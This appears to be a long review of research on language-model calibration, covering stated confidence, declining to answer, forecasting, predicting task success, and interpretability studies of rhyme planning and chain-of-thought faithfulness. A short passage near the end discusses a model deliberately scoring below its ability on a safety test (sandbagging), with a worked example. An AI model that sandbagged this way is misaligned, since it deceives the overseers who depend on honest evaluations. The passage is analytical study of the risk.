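Both types of model guessed about equally well, and even perfect guesses would have scored only 56.8%. The reasoning models' lower error therefore can't come from higher accuracy, although it could on Humanity's Last Exam. In the fifth row, a value of 1 would mean that a model's confidence didn't vary with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, with confidence that averaged 80% and barely changed with the margin.

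The life tables are public, so some models may have memorised them. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3. On answers with no such evidence, ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models, so reasoning models were still better calibrated. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each had only 35 to 45 of these answers, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 692, and its ECE on them was 0.037.

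Reasoning probably helps calibration less in general than the LifeEval results suggest. A model can work out the chance of dying between 73 and 83 by reasoning about how lifespans vary, but it can't calculate in a similar way whether it has remembered a fact correctly. Reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.06 on the science trivia, compared with 0.07 for chat models, and 0.10 on true-or-false trivia, compared with 0.12. Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, gave the answers in HaluEval an average confidence of 96%, though about half of them were false.

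Other tests of 2025 models found that confidence barely varied with accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that five models mostly stated more than 90% confidence on 10,000 reasoning problems, although their accuracy varied considerably. Ghosh and Panday gave four models 6,000 questions each in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro was 99.5% confident on average and 80.9% accurate, and its confidence was almost uncorrelated with whether it was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.122.

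Ghosh and Panday conclude that the least able models are the most overconfident, as in the Dunning-Kruger effect in people. This conclusion depends heavily on Kimi K2, which was 95.7% confident and 23.3% accurate. On one test with four options per question, Kimi K2 scored 6.6%, although random guessing would score 25%. A grading fault seems more likely than a model that bad. The reported standard deviation of Claude's scores is also impossible. It is 41 points, but scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 86 can't have a standard deviation above 35. The study is therefore weak evidence for its main claim.

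### More confidence in their own answers

In HaluEval, the prompt described the supplied answer as the model's own. That may have raised the models' confidence, judging by the main experiment of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. They showed each of the six open models a question with an answer and asked how confident it was in that answer. The same answer appeared in the user's message in one version and as the model's earlier reply in the other.

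The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal scales, and calibration was worse with all three methods. The same pattern appeared in mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and questions without listed options. For GPT-5.2, the only closed model tested, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points respectively, so the bias isn't limited to small or old models.

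Models' known tendency to agree too readily with users would produce the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it is right, as if it would have answered differently if the answer were wrong. The finding fits Tsui's experiment, in which models corrected a planted error more often in the user's text than in their own.

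However, on the multiple-choice questions, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so it hadn't chosen at least three of them. The wording also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer". The experiment shows that models express more confidence in an answer when it is labelled as theirs, which is a little different from being more confident in answers they have worked out.

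Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. The method requires no training and little extra computation, and it clearly reduced expected calibration error (ECE). It may work mainly by lowering every confidence score, because when the researchers plotted right and wrong answers separately, confidence shifted in broadly the same way for both. Lowering every score would help an overconfident model but would worsen calibration on easy questions where a model is already too cautious.

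### Training that rewards accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable problems gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in this training discourages a model from giving 100% every time. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues add a penalty based on the Brier score. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

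*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

The slope of the expected reward with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so it is highest when *q* equals *p*. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, and stating 100% earns 0.20.

Without the first term, *y*, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. With both terms, a model that states its confidence accurately scores *p*², which increases with *p*, so it still scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose penalties for wrong answers that have a similar purpose, but each penalty only tests whether a model's confidence is above or below one threshold.

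Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe several other methods that address the training on human preferences that damaged GPT-4's calibration. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which stand in for human raters during this training, tend to prefer confident replies whether or not they are correct, and they corrected the reward models for this bias. Xiao and colleagues (2025) blamed training that concentrates probability on the preferred answer and neglects other plausible ones, and they added another round of training to restore calibration. Luo and colleagues (2025) used the base model's well-calibrated probabilities to guide adjustments to the instruction-tuned model, a method that requires no answer key.

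All of these methods need either known answers or a well-calibrated model to learn from. They are hardest to apply to open-ended requests, such as for advice or a long report, where a reply can be partly right and it isn't clear what a single confidence score would refer to.

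## Declining to answer, forecasting and choosing tasks

Stating 60% confidence instead of 90% is useful only if it changes a decision. A model with low confidence in its answer might decline the question, give cautious odds on an event, or turn down a task it would probably fail. In tests of these choices, newer models give fewer wrong answers than older ones, but mostly because they have more knowledge. The best evidence that some have also become better at recognising gaps in their knowledge comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, both released in 2026.

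### Tests that accept "I don't know"

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024), the set of short factual questions on which GPT-5-mini declined far more often than o4-mini, counts declined questions separately from wrong answers. Its designers also suggested penalizing wrong answers, much as Kalai and colleagues later proposed, but developers can still report accuracy alone. Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracy of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on a revised version, SimpleQA Verified. So Gemini 3 Pro could recall more facts, but the figure doesn't show how many of the other 28% of questions it declined and how many it got wrong.

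*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, made the penalty part of the main score. An automated system wrote the test's 6,000 questions, on 42 topics, from authoritative sources. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as declining. The models have no tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

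A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and anything else scores 0. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%.

In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of 36 models, at 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

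### What the hallucination rate leaves out

The test's best-known figure is its hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers that were not right:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

It is meant to show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Here are two imaginary models that each face 100 questions:

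| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55 | 27 | 18 | 60% | 28 |
| Model B | 20 | 32 | 48 | 40% | −12 |

Model B has a lower hallucination rate than Model A but gives more wrong answers. When it answers, it is wrong 62% of the time, compared with 33% for Model A.

A high hallucination rate doesn't prove bad judgement either. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question and estimates that chance correctly. Its best policy on 100 questions is to answer them all, which gives on average 70 right answers, 30 wrong ones and a net score of 40. Its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines.

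The rate can rise even when a model answers more questions correctly. If a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong and declines 9, its rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, the rate becomes 12/20, or 60%. This can lower the model's score in the company's overall ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10% of the ranking's weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination, so this model would score 10.04 points on the two parts before the extra correct answer and 10.00 afterwards. But the ranking does reward declining, unlike most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined.

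Models that know very little can have the lowest hallucination rates. On one version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

### Whether newer models know more or guess less

The next table gives results per 100 questions on the original 6,000-question test. The first three rows come from Jackson and colleagues. The last two are calculated from later versions of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, by subtracting the net score from accuracy to get the share of wrong answers.

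| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |

GPT-5.5 gave 12 fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, although it was slightly more likely to guess when it lacked the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 4.1, but its hallucination rate was 25 points higher. In both comparisons, the newer model had fewer gaps in its knowledge but was no better at declining questions it couldn't answer.

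That comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, because the rate is based on different questions for each model. As a model learns more, the questions it still can't answer may increasingly be ones where it firmly believes a wrong answer, and those are the hardest to decline. A fairer comparison would count how often each model declines questions that neither answers correctly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, had a hallucination rate 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Judging by the leaderboard, its accuracy was no higher, so the improvement must have come from a greater willingness to decline to answer rather than from extra knowledge.

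Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate later fell for OpenAI's models, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort, while accuracy rose by four points. A model can lower its rate by declining at random, but it also loses right answers. For example, a model with 57 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 3 refusals would have to drop about a quarter of its answers to reach 51%, losing about 15 right ones. GPT-6 Astra gained right answers instead, so it was probably declining mainly where it would have been wrong. New knowledge could have hidden some losses, but the model would have needed a lot of it to offset the effect of declining at random.

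OpenAI reports far lower hallucination rates for the same two models. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that the rate given for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% during launch day, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. Its measure gives 2% where Artificial Analysis' gives 51%, so it must be counting something different or using much easier questions. Both measures show a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

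### Rates in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version. It removed questions that most models could answer and the 600 it had published, then added new ones. Most models scored lower as a result, so the new rates aren't comparable with the old ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% isn't evidence that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Fable 5.2. No model outside the Fable 5.2 family has a net score above 64, which limits how many questions the others can have answered correctly. The ranges in the table use that limit. Artificial Analysis reported the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models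 in October.

| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% | 79 | 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | 77 or fewer | 13 or more |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 76 or fewer | 12 or more |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 68 or fewer | 11 or fewer |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 66 or fewer | 4 or fewer |

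Gemini 4 Argon almost never guesses, but it answers at least 13 fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Argon gets 65 right, it gets about 1.4 wrong, and it is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If it gets fewer right, that threshold is higher.

More reasoning doesn't seem to make Gemini 4 Carbon more cautious. Its rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. This result comes from only one model, but Kirichenko and colleagues also found that giving a reasoning model more tokens didn't make it decline more often.

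The gap between 4% and 59% for leading models from the same season suggests that developers can choose how cautious a model is. It also means that willingness to guess is not a fixed property of language models and may never have been one.

### Forecasting

Forecasts are a cleaner test of confidence because a model can't have memorised the result of an event that hasn't happened yet. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. All the questions were settled after 1 October 2025, the latest date covered by any of the models' training data. About half concerned sports or politics.

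The outcome was "yes" for 40% of the questions, so always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time.

| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 |

All five models were overconfident, although the prompt told them to be calibrated and explained what that meant. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. With 300 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so the differences in accuracy between models could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the differences in confidence.

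Nel's headline result is that GPT-5.2 has an expected calibration error of 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The GPT-5.2 figure is almost certainly the result of a scoring mistake. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and the probability that the outcome would be "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a probability above 50% on all but one question. If these were probabilities of "yes", it would have predicted "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time. It was right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and given the probability that "no" was correct. The scoring then treated "no, 95%" as a 95% chance of "yes".

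By the same check, if the other models' stated figures were really chances of "yes", DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen would have been right only 46% to 52% of the time, far below their actual accuracy. Claude would have been right 66% of the time, close to its actual 69%. So Claude mostly followed the format and the others often didn't. These format errors also undermine the finding that only Claude did better than someone who gave every question a 40% chance. They don't affect the average confidences in the table, which treat a 5% chance of "yes" and 95% confidence in "no" as the same thing.

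Even Claude's forecasts weren't very informative. Its Brier score was 0.227, and forecasting 40% on every question would have scored 0.24. Nel cites 0.15 to 0.20 as typical of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and 0.12 to 0.18 for prediction markets. But those scores come from other questions and from people who could read the news. The models had only the question and its rules, and a sports result in November is hard to predict with information from April.

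ForecastBench (Karger et al., 2024) directly compares forecasts by people and language models on 1,000 questions, which its software keeps up to date. Expert forecasters did significantly better than the best language models of that year. Models have changed so much since then that the result is mainly a baseline for later comparisons.

### Predicting success before starting

An agent's most useful forecast is often whether it can do the task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments that tested such forecasts by models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families.

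In the first experiment, each model estimated its probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks in one attempt. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very damaging mistake. The models attempted the tasks separately from making the estimates. The researchers switched off reasoning in models that had it, because those models could otherwise have solved the task in their chain of thought before giving the estimate.

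Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, as measured by AUROC. More capable Llama and GPT models did no better than less capable ones on either measure. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC tended to improve.

The fall in overconfidence across Claude models is weak evidence of better self-knowledge, because overconfidence also falls when a model simply solves more tasks. Solving more tasks doesn't in itself raise AUROC, so the Claude trend in AUROC is more informative, but most Claude models started from a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

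People may not be much better at predicting their own performance. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which people and language models predicted how well they would do at trivia and at interpreting drawings. The models' predictions were about as accurate as people's, or better. The programming tasks have no human comparison.

### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. It could decline a contract at no cost, or accept it and earn $1 for a correct program or lose $1 for a faulty one. The earlier contracts, programs and results stayed in the prompt so the model could learn from them. Its instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

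The researchers took 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. Each game offered nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences. Each model played all 512, so exactly half of the contracts it was offered were solvable. On average, accepting every contract earned nothing, and perfect judgement would have earned 50 cents per contract offered, or $4.50 per game.

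If a model accepts a share *s* of the solvable contracts and a share *u* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

(*s* − *u*)/2.

For example, accepting 80% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents. A model can raise its profit just by becoming more selective, without getting better at telling the two apart, as long as the contracts it stops accepting are mostly unsolvable.

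This is mostly what happened in the models that learned. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it accepted about half. Its profits rose, but its AUROC didn't improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. More capable models tended to learn more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Every model remained overconfident. After failing about half or less of the tasks they accepted, they still predicted success on more than half of the new ones.

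The game may have been easier than real work because it left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. Those are probably the tasks where a model's own chances of success are hardest to judge.

### Whether the choices were rational

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether models made bad decisions because their confidence estimates were bad or because they ignored good estimates. For each level of winnings so far, they looked for a confidence threshold above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. At each level, one threshold correctly predicted nearly all of a model's decisions. The models therefore acted consistently with their estimates, and the main problem was the estimates themselves.

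They then used the thresholds to work out how much a model valued money. At its threshold *p*, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility *u* satisfies

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

Suppose the threshold is 70% when a model has won nothing. If we set *u*(0) to 0 and *u*(1) to 1, then *u*(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts for more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which explains why a small drop in confidence could greatly reduce the number of contracts they accepted.

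The paper also treats the fact that every model's utility increased with its winnings as a sign of rationality. But the equation guarantees this for any thresholds between 0 and 1, so no model could have failed that test. The apparent risk aversion also has another possible explanation. A model that had learned that it succeeds only about 50% of the time when it predicts 70% would decline everything below a stated 70%, even if it valued gains and losses equally. Its decisions would then be better calibrated than its stated percentages. Claude Sonnet 3.5 might be an example, since it came to accept about the right number of contracts while still predicting too many successes.

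### Estimates during a task

The third experiment could fully include reasoning models because its tasks were too long to solve in a chain of thought. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models attempted 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs in real programs. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task. It estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work.

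Most models' estimates did not improve as the models read the code and tried things out. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. In four of the ten set-ups, all with OpenAI models, the last estimate distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the first.

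The Sonnet models' estimates became more informative in the early steps, but later became less informative than they had been at the start. Their confidence at first rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, but it kept rising on the failed tasks, so the difference eventually shrank. Perhaps each completed step of a repair looked like progress, whether or not the repair was right. Judging their own work may also have raised their confidence, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models express more confidence in an answer when it is labelled as theirs.

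Several Sonnet models judged their work much more accurately when asked to reflect on it after submission. A user who can ask such a model about its chances of success only once should probably ask then.

The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning training to encourage models to notice when they were going wrong. Reasoning helped with life expectancy in the study by Michael and colleagues, but a model can't calculate whether a repair will pass tests it can't see.

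### What poor self-knowledge prevents

Overconfidence also limits some harmful uses of these models. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack in which a failed step alerts the target, so an agent that can't predict its failures is more likely to be caught.

Another example is a model that deliberately scores below its ability on a safety test. Suppose it aims for 60% and believes it can solve 90% of the questions, but can solve only 70%. It would answer two thirds of the questions honestly and get the rest wrong on purpose, ending up with about 47%. A score that far below expectations might attract attention. The researchers warn that this protection could disappear quickly if calibration improves.

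The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. The first two experiments would be quick to repeat, since each run took half an hour or less on a laptop connected to the companies' models. The contract game would need harder tasks because it depends on having enough tasks that a model fails, and the researchers already had to replace some for these two models.

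## Evidence from inside the models and from their written reasoning

Different processes can produce the same answer, so a score doesn't show how a model reached it. A model writing a couplet might choose the rhyming word in advance and write towards it, or find one at the last moment. Asking the model isn't a reliable way to find out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. It estimates the sum, works out the last digit separately, and combines the two, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as schools teach.

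A model with a low score can also have information that its answers don't show. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports trials in which a model's answers were right 50% of the time, while a probe that read the model's internal activity was right 89.8% of the time. The probe still did fairly well when the researchers removed the premises, so part of its success came from recognising plausible statements.

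For every token, each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can read these numbers with a probe, or change them and see whether the output changes. Changing them gives stronger evidence, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 30 million features, many of which become active for one recognisable concept, such as rabbits. When they gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

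When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The new line no longer compared the hunger to an animal, so the planned word had shaped the words leading up to it. Intervening at other tokens had no effect.

They also inserted words that the model had not planned, by activating features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the new line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Few of these lines would have ended in "rabbit" or "green" by chance, so this is strong evidence that the model can choose a word in advance and write towards it.

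The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so their evidence doesn't show that the model always plans ahead. Either the model sometimes improvises or their tools missed some words. More generally, the tools gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

### How far ahead other models plan

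In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but its features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so it seems to have improvised. The model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task it had to sort pairs by their second item, which Python programmers select with the number 1. Features for that "1" were active before the model wrote the comma that precedes it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed.

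Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called such planning universal. They changed the hidden state at the end of a poem's first line to make the next line rhyme with a different sound, and this usually worked about as often as the models rhymed unaided. In most models, however, the change worked well only at the last word of the line, not at the line break. Changing that word's hidden state may only change the sound that the model later retrieves to produce a rhyme, which doesn't require a plan.

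Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether three families of open models plan a rhyme at the line break. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state there. But when they replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme, up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever did, so a successful probe does not by itself show that a model is planning.

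A second test by Maar and colleagues gives better evidence. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. All the models chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the line must have led towards it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found much less of this in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They could redirect the larger models to a new rhyme, but the words the models then wrote led to it no better than the original words did.

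Planning one word ahead was easier to find. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right next word is "an" only because "accountant" follows. The 14-billion-parameter model usually got this right, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Strengthening the features for the planned word corrected many of the mid-sized models' mistakes. Planning a word or short phrase ahead therefore seems fairly common and improves with model size. The evidence for planning a whole line comes from only a few models.

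A rhyme is also a much simpler goal than stacking blocks, where each action has to make the next one possible. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used a task closer to that kind of planning. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point, and the model has to name the first point on the path that ends at a given target. It has to trace the links to do better than guessing.

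After training on the task, GPT-4o could trace paths of up to five steps without writing out its working. GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off and a few examples in the prompt, could trace up to seven. These figures are generous because a model got credit for a path length if it beat chance with any one of five different numbers of paths. Models trained to write out the tracing solved 20-step paths, the longest in the test. In an earlier study, small models trained on a mixture of short and long paths traced at least 15 steps without writing anything. The limit may therefore come from what models learn in ordinary training, but current models probably still need to write out their working to produce plans with hundreds of actions.

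### Familiar names and invented answers

Lindsey and colleagues also examined what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a factual question. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. This reply came from a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default whenever a user asks something. A question about Michael Jordan activates features for familiar people, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model reply "Basketball". When the researchers activated the familiarity features for the Batkin question, the model named a sport at random, in one case chess.

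The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. The model named a famous paper when asked for one by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but he didn't write it. The familiarity features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

This explains one way a model can invent an answer, but the evidence comes from a handful of questions put to one model. The researchers also had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They say they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

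### Predicting correctness from internal activity

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models' hidden states contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence does. They trained a probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict whether an answer would be right, based on the model's hidden state just before it answered. The table shows the expected calibration error for Qwen3-14B on new questions.

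| Question set | Accuracy | Error of stated confidence | Error of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Part of this advantage comes from training. The probe could learn the right general level of confidence from 10,000 marked answers, while the model's stated confidence had no such correction. On SimpleQA Verified, always giving 0% confidence would have produced an error of 0.066, slightly lower than the probe's. But correcting the general level can't explain why the probe was also better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on EntityQuestions, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.81 for stated confidence.

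The probe was much worse at comparing different answers to the same question, with an AUROC of only 0.65. It picked the best of several answers about as well as a majority vote. It therefore mostly detected which questions the model could answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to a simple measure of question difficulty, though they helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

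*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller advantage for the probe in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events. The probe halved the calibration error, from 0.093 to 0.044, but its AUROC was 0.756, compared with 0.758 for the model's stated confidence. The stated confidence was therefore as informative as the probe and only needed rescaling. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was better on both measures.

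According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), a model can fail to state the better estimate because accuracy and stated confidence correspond to separate patterns of internal activity, and it can raise one without the other. Training can bring them closer together. Xi and colleagues replaced the stated confidence in Qwen3-14B's answers with the probe's estimates and trained the base version of the model on the result. On the three question sets that the probe hadn't been trained on, the average error of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113.

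The probes worked on factual questions and forecasts, but they don't always work as well on other kinds of questions. On mathematics problems, the probe trained on trivia still ranked answers usefully, but its percentages were no longer accurate. Outside researchers can also train probes only on models whose internal numbers they can access, so these results come from open models that are much weaker than the best commercial ones.

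### Whether a chain of thought shows how a model reached its answer

Researchers often treat a chain of thought as a record of what a model noticed. That is how they learned that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some disguised planning domains, and that DeepSeek-R1 noticed contradictions it left out of its answers. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to this reading because reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so it can reinforce reasoning that is wrong or meaningless. They accept that writing the extra text raises accuracy, but deny that this means the text shows what is happening inside the model.

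They give the example of DeepSeek-R1 writing "aha" partway through a problem. They argue that a person who says this has just realised something, whereas the model has only added a token to its input. That argument is slightly hasty, because the internal activity that produced the "aha" may reflect a discovery, just as the "rabbit" features were active before the model wrote "rabbit".

The group's experiments for *Beyond Semantics* (2025) are stronger evidence. The group trained models to find paths through mazes. Some of the training examples included a record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm. The record listed each square A* considered, the distance travelled to reach it and the estimated distance left to the goal, so a program could check the models' written working as well as their paths. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes the results. Models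 trained only on correct records sometimes wrote invalid ones and still found a correct path. Training models on incorrect or irrelevant records instead did not lower accuracy.

So extra text can help a model even if it doesn't describe a valid solution. But these models learned to imitate records of one algorithm on one kind of puzzle, so the result doesn't show that written steps are meaningless in a reasoning model that learned to write its own steps for many kinds of problem. Quanta Magazine also mentions a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots could replace readable steps. Dots let a model do more computation, but they can't record an intermediate result for later use.

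Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps in the working of open reasoning models, mostly on mathematics problems. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the change in the probability of its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too:

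score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Steps that scored 0.005 or less were classed as decorative. These made up nearly 30% of steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B.

These figures probably overstate how much of the written reasoning is useless. If a problem takes ten steps, a model that must answer after the first has to guess the answer regardless of whether that step is correct, so the step scores close to zero even if the other nine depend on it. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished solutions preserved most of the accuracy, but the later steps already contained the results of the removed ones.

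A training experiment avoids this problem. After learning from 300 shortened solutions, the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B kept its accuracy of 88% on a mathematics test and used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, a reduction of a third, although the paper gives it as 66%. So some steps were unnecessary, but others mattered, because removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy.

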